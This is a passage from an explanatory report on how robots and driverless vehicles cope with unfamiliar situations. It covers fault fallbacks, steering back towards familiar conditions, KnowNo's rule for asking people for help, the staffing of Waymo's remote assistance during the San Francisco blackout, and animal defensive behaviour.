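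McGhan and colleagues ran the system on a simulated Mars rover and a simulated laboratory robot, in scenarios where new goals and unexpected failures required a new plan. The demonstrations were small and used stand-ins for some of the higher-level components. The team could also introduce faults through the state estimator, the component that would have to discover them on a real mission. The tests therefore support the claim that the layers can replan together once the problem has been identified, which is easier than identifying it. NASA had already flown a related system, Remote Agent, on the Deep Space One spacecraft, but only in a short experiment under very controlled conditions.

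EELS, a snake-like robot from JPL that drives itself with screws along its body, has gone further in the field. Its designers want to send such a robot to places like the geysers of Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. In *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before*, Thakker, Paton and colleagues (2024) argue that a rover's habit of halting and waiting for Earth suits Mars, which engineers understand fairly well, but may fail where the surroundings are changing and messages take a long time. They add that a robot with no tolerance for risk might never move on Enceladus. In a vertical shaft, EELS holds itself up by pushing against the walls, so it would fall if it switched off its motors.

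Fog, dust or snow can block the robot's cameras and lidar, and its fault detection may miss the problem. The robot needs a fallback that works without them, so its lowest control loop uses only measurements of its joints and the forces on them. Thakker and colleagues compare this to a blind climber's ascent of El Capitan. Moving by touch is less accurate, and the error in the robot's estimated position grows with distance, so it has to raise its head and scan from time to time.

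On the Athabasca Glacier in Canada, EELS used touch-based control to descend 1.5 metres into a moulin, a shaft that meltwater cuts through ice, while flowing water was reshaping the walls. This is better evidence than a simulation because the changing terrain was real. But the descent was short, and it tested movement far more than the ability to diagnose an unforeseen fault or weigh risks over a whole mission.

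Even this design has a kind of halt. In a scenario Thakker and colleagues describe, the robot approaches a crater that its cameras have missed, and its front segment loses contact with the ground. The robot infers that it is less stable and changes shape to brace itself. It cannot drive in that posture, but it is much less likely to fall and has time to gather more data before moving again.

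## Steering back towards familiar conditions

The fallbacks in the previous section mostly depend on things engineers settled in advance, such as a stopping distance or a list of landing sites, and these may be wrong in a novel situation. The machine can still measure how unfamiliar its surroundings look, and whether its last action made them look more or less so. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) proposes using that measurement to choose actions that lead back to familiar conditions. One example is an aircraft that has sunk so close to the ground that the disturbed air makes it hard to control. Climbing returns it to conditions its controller can handle, and it could find this out without any model of the airflow.

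### Choosing actions by their effect on the error

The method scores images with a variational autoencoder, which is related to the autoencoder that Richter and Roy put on their robot. The encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw. The score is again the reconstruction error. Maguire and colleagues trained the network on 72,000 small camera images from an hour of driving on obstacle-free city streets in CARLA, an open-source simulator.

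The program raises an alarm when it predicts that the error will cross a threshold. Every twentieth of a second, it fits a parabola to the last 15 errors and extends the curve by 7 time steps, about a third of a second. If at least the last three extrapolated values are above the threshold, the program takes control for 30 time steps, or 1.5 seconds.

During that time it has to discover which commands help. A command consists of two numbers, one for braking or accelerating and one for steering. After each command, the program records how fast the smoothed error is changing. It then fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives, for every possible command $a$, a predicted rate of change $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$, which is large for commands unlike any the car has tried. Since a low rate is good, the next command is the one that maximises

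$$-\mu(a)+\sqrt{\beta_i}\,\sigma(a).$$

The second term rewards trying something new. Its weight $\beta_i$ starts at 0.07 and reaches zero after five steps, after which the program picks the command with the best prediction. The car therefore experiments for a quarter of a second, or 1.4 metres at 20 km/h. The program also penalises older results, because a command that helped a second ago may not help now.

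The program minimises the error's rate of change because in some emergencies no command will lower the error. As a car approaches an obstacle it can't get around, the obstacle fills more of the picture and the error rises whatever the car does. Suppose the error rises by 4 per step if the car coasts and by 1 if it brakes hard. The program would choose braking because it gives the lowest rate. If swerving would lower the error by 2 per step, the program would choose that instead. Comparing the errors themselves would also put commands tried late at a disadvantage, because the obstacle is closer by then.

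### Nine obstacles in a simulator

Maguire and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car, motorcycle, vending machine or street sign, in the car's path in nine scenarios. The simulator's autopilot drove with its collision avoidance switched off, so without intervention the car always hit the obstacle. With the new method, the car avoided a collision in an average of 71% of runs at 20 km/h and 68.8% at 30 km/h. With random commands, it avoided one in 24% and 25% of runs, respectively. In the faster tests, a person triggered both responses at the same point, so those runs test only the choice of actions, not the alarm.

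Curved roads were harder, because a car that swerves towards the inside of the bend has to steer much more sharply to get clear. At 30 km/h the success rate averaged 52% in the four curved-road scenarios and 82% in the other five. The lowest rate was 25%, for a parked car on a bend. A street sign at the same place was easier to avoid, with a rate of 57.5%. The alarm also came late, when the car was about 8 metres from the obstacle on average, which leaves 1.4 seconds at 20 km/h.

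A car travelling at 20 or 30 km/h can nevertheless stop within eight metres. Braking at 5 m/s², the rate assumed for the backup controller in the previous section, it needs 3.1 metres from 20 km/h and 6.9 metres from 30 km/h. Braking fully at the alarm should have prevented most of the collisions at the lower speed, and perhaps at the higher speed, depending on where the person triggered the response. Maguire and colleagues did not test this. They compared their method with random commands and with doing nothing, and almost any sensible automatic response would do better than either.

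The paper's stated aim was to show that reducing uncertainty can produce effective actions, not to build the best obstacle avoidance for cars. The gap between 71% and 24% shows that the error contains usable information about how to get back to familiar conditions. But engineers already know what the brake does when a car faces an obstacle. The method would be more valuable on a machine for which nobody knows the equivalent of braking, and it has not been tested on one.

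### Learning to keep surprise low

An agent can also learn in advance to keep its surroundings predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Throughout an episode, such as one game, the agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has encountered so far. Its reward for reaching state $s_t$ is

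$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that state beforehand. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative of this number. With natural logarithms, a state with a probability of one half costs the agent 0.7 units, and a state with a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

This reward isn't based on winning or safety, yet it produced useful behaviour in environments that kept creating problems for the agent. In Tetris, falling blocks pile up in ever-changing patterns unless the player clears them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly, as well as one trained directly to avoid losing. In two scenarios based on the game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge, and another stayed on a pedestal while objects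 hit it. By contrast, agents rewarded for novelty made the humanoid jump off both the cliff and the pedestal, because it could fall in many different ways.

When Berseth and colleagues added the same reward to an ordinary one, a humanoid learning to walk improved faster and fell less. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used this combination in simulated energy pricing, where it made energy use steadier.

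These successes depend on an unstable environment. In a stable one, the agent can keep its surprise low by doing very little, so Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games. Their agents also learned over many episodes in which falling did no harm, whereas a car in an emergency gets one attempt. The agent builds its model of what is normal from the current episode, so if it spends long enough in a flooded street, the flood will become familiar.

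### Familiar surroundings can be dangerous

Steering by familiarity works only if the actions that make a robot's surroundings more familiar also make it safer. In the CARLA tests, the error fell sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. The turn also took the car out of the obstacle's way, so the lower error reflected a real reduction in danger. A robot that could turn its camera independently of its wheels could get the same low error by looking away from the obstacle while still driving towards it.

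Familiar conditions can also be dangerous. An autoencoder trained on images of a city's streets would reconstruct a level crossing well, so a car stalled on the rails would measure no rise in reconstruction error until the train came into view. Conversely, a car that steers towards familiar conditions would tend to avoid a grass verge if no training image was taken from one, even though the verge may be the best escape from a head-on collision.

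A hypothetical example shows how the choice can go wrong. A car comes upon a strange heap of rubble on a two-lane road while an approaching truck is still out of sight.

| Action | Change in error per step | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane | +1 | 2% |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | −2 | 20% |
| Swerve onto the grass | +3 | 1% |

The rule picks the oncoming lane because an empty lane is the most familiar sight available. It would work much better if the program excluded actions it could identify as dangerous and used familiarity only to choose among the rest.

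*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) combines the two kinds of knowledge. The robot has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. A safety filter forbids both known failures and outcomes the model cannot predict reliably. It uses the reachability analysis used for backup controllers to find actions that avoid both. In one test, a robot arm played Jenga and had to avoid toppling the tower of blocks, with most of the ways the tower could fall missing from the training data.

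A small example in the same paper shows why the filter cannot just check whether a predicted scene looks familiar. The training data contained no runs in which a simulated car entered a certain forbidden area. When the world model predicted such a run, it showed the car jumping out of the area to a safe spot. The prediction looked normal because the model had replaced the unknown outcome with a familiar one. Seo and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of networks and measure how much the networks disagree about the step from one state to the next. They report that, on a real robot arm, the filter detected risks early and proposed safe, familiar actions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a correction during operation that makes the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong.

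No such filter can tell apart situations that look the same in its inputs. A world model compresses each image into a short description and may drop details that matter for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can then have the same description, so the filter has to treat them alike. Of the three designs it compared, the one that added a separate encoder, trained only on examples labelled safe or unsafe, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But people have to supply the labels, and they can label only the dangers they know about.

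### The dark-room objection

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about the same premise as it applies to living things. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act to minimise free energy, which is an upper limit on their surprise. Critics reply that if this were right, animals would find a dark, unchanging room, the least surprising place of all, and stay there, but they explore and play.

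*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) answers the objection by separating two quantities. $H(s)$ measures how much the sensory input $s$ varies, and a dark room makes it small. $H(s\mid m)$ is the average surprise of that input to an agent with a model $m$ of the world. If a person's model gives an hour of unbroken darkness a probability of one in a hundred, that hour has a surprise of 4.6 nats, however little the darkness varies. The person therefore leaves to find the light and movement that the model predicts. Some animals live in dark caves, and their models predict darkness.

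The theorist objects that a suitable model can make any behaviour count as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each recording a pink blob in the corner of its picture. Each robot then minimises surprise under its own model. The first expects sharply defined objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a clearer view. The second expects pictures made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects fine texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

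The physicist answers that evolution, or a robot's designer, selects the models that do well. The philosopher accepts much of this but doubts that the principle explains every important feature of a mind. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related concerns, including whether the theory can predict which surroundings an organism will seek out and how it will explore them.

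The reply is sound, but a robot has no evolutionary history, so its designers must give it a model under which dangerous states are surprising. They do not know in advance which states will be dangerous in a novel situation. The score must also measure surprise relative to that model. Reconstruction error measures this only roughly, since an autoencoder can often reproduce a blank wall well even if it was trained on busy streets. The reply helps even less with an agent like those of Berseth and colleagues, which learns its model as it acts and would soon come to expect the dark. Their method relies on the environment to keep disturbing the agent, which may not happen in a quiet storeroom.

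### When to probe and when to retreat

Friston's defenders also answer that an agent that looks far enough ahead will be curious. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that minimising prediction error over the long term requires actions that gather information, and that these lead the agent out of the dark room. Berseth and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated haunted house, where enemies chased the agent but could not follow it into one safe room. The doors on the way there were in different places each time, so finding them was surprising. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on and had much less later. But it learned this only after the researchers added a reward for visiting new places. Without that reward, it never explored far enough to find the room.

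Exploring costs little in a simulator. A robot at work has to compare the price of a probe, such as prodding an unknown object or edging forward for a better view, with the price of retreating. The stopping rule for cars extends to this choice, with $p$ and $G$ as before and $R$ as the cost of a retreat. A probe costs $C$ and reveals the truth, after which the robot retreats only if it has to. The average costs are

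$$\text{carry on: } pG,\qquad \text{retreat: } R,\qquad \text{probe: } C+pR .$$

With $G=1000$, $R=50$ and $C=10$, probing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between about 1% and 80%. The robot should carry on if $p$ is lower and retreat at once if it is higher.

This assumes the probe is harmless. If there is a real danger and the probe has a 10% chance of setting it off, the upper limit falls from 80% to about 28%. If the chance is 90%, probing is never the best choice. A gentle push is therefore a good way to investigate a cardboard box but not a sleeping dog. Many animals limit the risk by approaching a strange object in short advances and backing off in between.

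Whether a system should retreat or investigate also depends on how much time it has. A car 8 metres from an obstacle has no time to find out what it is, but a rover facing an odd rock has plenty of time to study it. If the rover retreats without learning anything, the next such rock will be just as strange. Moving elsewhere also will not return a robot to familiar conditions if snow covers the whole city or if its own wheel is bent.

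Retreat is most reliable when the robot has evidence that its destination is safe or useful as well as familiar. *Retrieve to Act* (2026) deals with robot arms that fail because they start in an unusual pose. Before the task begins, a learned model picks a starting pose like those in the training demonstrations, and the arm moves there. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot first pauses, in case the disturbance passes. If pausing fails, it shifts its position slightly, and if that fails too, it restarts from a state like those that led to success before. Recovery time counts towards a fixed limit, so the robot cannot keep trying forever.

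A mobile robot can also return to familiar conditions by retracing its path. The robot in *InFeR* (2025) divides its camera view into left, centre and right and marks the parts that look unfamiliar. It then backs up through known safe states or turns away from the marked parts. If it is still in unfamiliar surroundings after a set number of attempts, it halts and calls for a person.

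## Asking a person for help

The robot in *InFeR* asks a person for help only after its own attempts to get back to familiar surroundings have failed. A heavier or faster machine could do damage during those attempts, so its designers would want it to ask sooner. But a robot that asks about every step doesn't save any work, so it needs a rule for deciding when it is uncertain enough to ask.

### A rule for when to ask

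The instruction "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The model writes four possible steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model must then pick the right letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning.

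A high score does not guarantee a right answer, since language models can be confidently wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares new scores with scores from past cases where people know the answer. The designers collect $N$ scenarios and label the right option $y_i$ in each. If $f(x)_y$ is the score of option $y$ in situation $x$, the error in scenario $i$ is

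$$\kappa_i=1-f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

They also choose a failure rate $\epsilon$ that they are willing to accept. Let $\hat q$ be the $k$th smallest error, where $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$:

$$C(x)=\{\,y: f(x)_y\ge 1-\hat q\,\}.$$

If this set has exactly one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

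Suppose there are nine past scenarios and the language model gave the right option scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With an accepted failure rate of 20%, $k$ is 8. The eighth smallest error (one minus the score) is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. For the ambiguous instruction, the plastic bowl scores 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.34. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might have scored 0.91 and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

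The 80% success rate follows from how the errors rank. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it is no larger than the eighth smallest old error, so the set contains the right option. This holds however bad the scores are, but a poor model produces a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of content, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%.

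For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences and uses the lowest score the right action received at any step. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

KnowNo was tested on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and the other tidied an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from the highest score downwards until their combined score passes a limit. It was tuned to plan as accurately as KnowNo, so that the two would differ mainly in how often they asked for help.

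| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests and asked less often than Simple Set. It still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the food test, though the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. The guarantee covers only the plan, and in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

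### Situations unlike the calibration cases

The guarantee depends on new scenarios coming from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, and a novel situation breaks that assumption. Suppose the robot moves from the kitchen to a chemistry laboratory, where somebody asks it to warm a flask. The language model gives 0.93 to heating the flask with its stopper in and 0.03 to taking the stopper out first. Only the first option passes the threshold of 0.30, so the robot heats the sealed flask without asking for help.

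KnowNo therefore deals with ambiguity much better than with novelty. In a strange scene, the language model may give the possible actions similar scores, and the robot will ask for help. But the model may also give a wrong action a high score, and the robot will then act without asking. The calibration data cannot show how often each will happen. The guarantee also does not cover errors in perception, because the language model works from a text description of the scene. If the object detector reports a metal bowl as plastic, the robot may put it in the microwave without asking.

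Even in familiar surroundings, the guarantee holds only on average across tasks. A robot can meet an 85% success target while failing every task that involves hot oil, if those make up 5% of its tasks.

Later work has adjusted the language model as well as the threshold. Ren and colleagues had already found that an instruction-tuned version of their model produced smaller sets, averaging 1.86 options instead of 2.22, although it asked for help just as often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for conformal planning. It still draws its calibration scenarios from the same distribution as the robot's missions, so it does not solve the problem of the sealed flask.

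Designers can get some protection by calibrating more strictly. If the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$ between the old conditions and the new ones, the set still contains the right option with probability at least $1-\epsilon-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a designer who wants 80% has to calibrate for 90%, which lowers the threshold in the worked example from 0.30 to 0.10. The robot would then ask more questions in ordinary kitchens, but it would still heat the sealed flask, because the right option scored only 0.03. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies such corrections, known as robust conformal prediction, to planning. The correction above works only if the designer can put a limit on $\rho$ beforehand, which is hardly possible for a situation that nobody foresaw.

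### Remote assistance and its staff

KnowNo assumes that a person is there to answer. For driverless vehicles, that person usually works at a distance and helps many vehicles in turn. The industry calls this remote assistance. The person gives advice, and the vehicle keeps control of its own driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes how this works for Aurora's driverless trucks. When a truck meets an unusual road closure, for example, it sends a request, and a specialist suggests what to do. The truck follows the suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck should still be able to get to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

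Interiano was answering Edward Markey, a US senator who had sent questions to seven companies. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can also drive a vehicle themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told him in a reply dated 17 February 2026 that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any given time. About half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet size of 3,000 vehicles, so there is about one agent on duty for every 43 cars.

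A small staff is enough on a normal day because the agents do not watch the cars. Each agent takes a request from a shared pool, answers it, and is then free for the next one. Waymo says in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an answer arrives. The company sets staffing levels from forecasts based on the city, the time of day and the expected number of trips. Waymo can forecast demand on a Friday evening this way, but probably not a fire at an electrical substation.

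### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark along major routes. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm its decision before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

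This time, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of the junctions, so drivers had to swerve round them. One resident found five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended service that evening, as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday.

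Nusca (2025), in *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, quotes Waymo's first explanation, that the scale of the outage had left some cars stationary "longer than usual". In a fuller account, Waymo blamed the spike in confirmation requests and conceded that slow replies had added to the congestion. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures.

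Koopman saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. He told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block roads that people urgently need.

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers several possible causes of the jams. The outage might have cut off wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested. Or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests badly once there were more than its staff could handle, which can make delays grow faster than the shortage alone would. Waymo's explanation fits this last possibility best, although a simple shortage of agents would also fit. Smith also noticed that some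 robotaxis were blocking others. Staff would then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

He also returned to his argument about levels of automation. He thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4 if it waits for advice by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. Aurora's design, in which the truck should be safe without a reply, answers this objection on a freeway with a usable shoulder, but a robotaxi halfway across a city junction has fewer places to stop safely.

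Waymo's 7,000 crossings are good evidence that its cars could handle dark signals. But the company gave no figures for requests for help, blocked cars or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell what share of the crossings went wrong.

### How the queue grows

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose there are 70 helpers, as in Waymo's letter, and each takes 30 seconds per request. Together they can clear 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 100 a minute, hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises this to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits 4 minutes and 17 seconds for a helper.

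In general, if requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and helpers clear them at a lower rate $\mu$, the wait after $t$ minutes is

$$W=\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}-1\right)t .$$

Even if the rate fell back to 100 a minute after those ten minutes, the helpers would need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

Seventy helpers would be plenty if the cars became confused independently. With an average of 100 independent requests a minute, the number typically varies by about 10 either way. It would exceed 140, the most the helpers can handle, in fewer than one minute in a thousand, and they would soon catch up. In a blackout, all the cars have the same problem, so many of them request help at once. An operator that planned its staffing for independent requests will have too few helpers when one event confuses the whole fleet. The failure that stopped about a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan also affected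 many cars at once.

The operator in the example could hire 30 more helpers, enough to keep up with 200 requests a minute, but they would have little to do on most days, and an earthquake might produce 500 requests a minute. Reducing the number of requests would usually be better. Once a person has confirmed that the power is out in a district, every car there could use that answer. Waymo's software update takes a similar approach, but it deals with power cuts, and the next event to confuse the whole fleet may be something else. Whatever the cause, it would help to answer requests from cars blocking junctions first and to suspend new trips once the queue passes a set length.

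A car could also consider the delay when deciding whether to ask. Asking is a kind of probe. With the penalties assumed in the previous section, a probe with a penalty of 10 units was the best choice when the chance of danger was between about 1% and 80%. If a four-minute wait in a junction raises the penalty to 40, the range shrinks to between about 4% and 20%. The car should cross without asking if the chance of danger is below that range, and turn into a side street and park if it is above.

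### When the person is wrong

These calculations assume that the person answers correctly, as do KnowNo's guarantee and some theoretical agents that defer to a mentor. But on 12 January 2026, a remote agent for Waymo gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the case in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

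A school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt, but all six vehicles passed the bus illegally under Texas law. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles a month earlier to update their software after similar incidents.

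The car would have done better to keep waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that its software put the chance of a loading school bus at 60% and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

$$\frac{0.6\times0.05}{0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.95}\approx 7\%.$$

If driving past children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should stay put whenever the chance of doing so exceeds 0.1%. Even a second, independent "No" from another agent would lower that chance only to about 0.4%, still above the threshold. The car had little reason to hurry, since a school bus normally folds its stop arms and drives away within a minute or two.

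*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on all seven companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The claim is most plausible for dangers the car can detect. Waymo's letter mentions a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path. But the car at the school bus had asked for help because it was unsure what it was looking at, so its own reading of the scene was a weak check on the answer.

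The report also discusses whether the agent held a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, and the report describes only Waymo's overseas staff as lacking US licences, so a missing licence was probably not the cause. The report covers transmission delays at length too. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. These delays would matter if the agents were steering, but the wait in the invented queue is about a thousand times longer than the 250-millisecond delay.

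None of the seven companies disclosed how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because most requests need no answer. But regulators need the number of answers to estimate the risk of bad advice and to check whether the staff could cope with a surge. If agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got one in a thousand wrong, they would give bad advice ten times a day.

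### Help from police and firefighters

When neither the car nor its remote staff can clear a road, the work often falls to police and firefighters. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis coming to a standstill in the months before California approved commercial service in August 2023. During the blackout, police were already directing traffic by hand. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars. This should save time at the scene, but the training also takes up some of the responders' time.

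California adopted new rules in April 2026, and the parts about emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires makers of light driverless vehicles at level 4 or 5 to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever a vehicle is on a public road. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official near the vehicle must be able to reach them just as quickly through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

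Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, an electronic message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Officials set how long the order lasts and can extend it.

In a blackout, one such message could replace hundreds of separate requests, because it tells every car at once what to do. The company has to answer the telephone within 30 seconds and issue the direction within two minutes. The California DMV amended its definition of an avoidance area to match state law, which requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet". A car stuck in gridlock might still block the road long after the company has met both limits. Somebody also has to recognise the emergency and draw the area on a map, when officials are likely to be busy.

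The 30-second limits cover only calls from emergency officials. A company could meet the limits by answering those calls first while its own cars waited four minutes for an agent.

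## Making sense of a surprise: people, animals and machines modelled on them

While a robotaxi waits four minutes for a remote agent, its software could be working out what has changed. Engineers who want machines to do this have often borrowed from biology and psychology. Animals have to deal with unfamiliar threats, and people sometimes do well in emergencies they haven't trained for.

### Freezing, fleeing and investigating

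Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied how rodents defend themselves against predators. In one kind of experiment, a cat appeared on an open surface above the burrows where laboratory rats lived. According to *The characterization and modelling of antipredator defensive behavior*, the rats fled into the burrows and kept still. At first they gave ultrasonic cries about half the time, but the cries died down over the next hour or two. Then the rats investigated the place where they had seen the cat, a stage researchers call risk assessment. Throughout, they held back from eating, drinking, mating and fighting, and when they began eating on the surface again, their meals were shorter. In *Antipredator behavior of Swiss-Webster mice in a visible burrow system*, Blanchard, Parmigiani and colleagues (1995) found that mice in a similar burrow system stayed below for 14 hours or more after meeting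 a live cat.

An animal's response depends on how definite and how close the threat is. According to *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests*, a review that describes the Blanchards' tests, rats flee, freeze or attack when a live cat approaches, but turn to risk assessment when they only smell one. *The ecology of human fear* summarises the Blanchards' proposal that an animal attacks explosively when the threat is very near, freezes when it is further off and carries on as usual when it is far away. It adds that animals tend to flee if they have some control over the situation and to stay immobile if they have none.

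Freezing helps prey escape the notice of a distant predator and prepare to run or fight, as *Efficacy of Chronic Antidepressant Treatments in a New Model of Extreme Anxiety* explains. A robot's emergency stop and retreat resemble freezing and fleeing, but a robotaxi in a freeway lane is in more danger if other drivers fail to notice it. That evolution favoured freezing in rats is therefore no evidence that a car should stop.

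The sequence also varies between populations. Wild rodents tend to flee when laboratory rats would freeze. In *Are physiological and behavioural responses to stressors displayed concordantly*, wild city rats reacted much less to signs of a cat than laboratory rats do to cats, although a real cat would probably have alarmed them more. In *Antipredator responses towards cat fur in wild brown rats*, wild rats kept in outdoor enclosures spent less time at a feeding station with cat fur beside it, but they spent longer at the stations as the days went by. They may have got used to the smell or become hungrier, or the smell may have faded. A rat that hides for 14 hours misses a lot of food, so some decline in caution is useful if no cat appears.

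Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton proposed a theory of what happens when an animal has reasons both to advance and to retreat. *Comparison of two reaction-time-based and one foraging-based behavioral approach-avoidance tasks* lists the theory's three brain systems as one for approach, one for fight, flight or freezing, and one for resolving conflicts. Grain alone would draw a hungry rat forward, and a charging cat would drive it back. If the rat smells both grain and a cat, the conflict system holds back both actions and searches the surroundings and memory for anything that could resolve the conflict. According to *The reinforcement sensitivity theory affects questionnaire (RST-AQ)*, the animal then approaches if the expected reward outweighs the threat and withdraws if the threat is greater.

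Engineers can take from this theory the useful idea that an alarm need not select a response. It can suspend the current action and start a search for information. The theory is also consistent with the calculation for probing, in which a probe was worthwhile only at middling levels of danger.

Experiments with people give the theory some support. In *Dissecting the Function of Hippocampal Oscillations in a Human Anxiety Model*, volunteers played a computer game in which they could risk a loss to go for a reward. When the threat or the possible loss was greater, they went for the reward less often, and more slowly when they did. The effect appeared in a group of 20 and again in a group of 23. Gray and McNaughton would predict this slowing under conflict, but people take longer over almost any difficult choice, so the result doesn't distinguish their theory from others. *Preclinical and clinical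 evidence on the approach-avoidance conflict evaluation* (Rusconi, Rossetti and colleagues, 2022) reviews more direct evidence, from rodents and brain scans, that the hippocampus, a part of the brain also involved in memory, is central to holding back behaviour.

### Frames and the evidence that fits them

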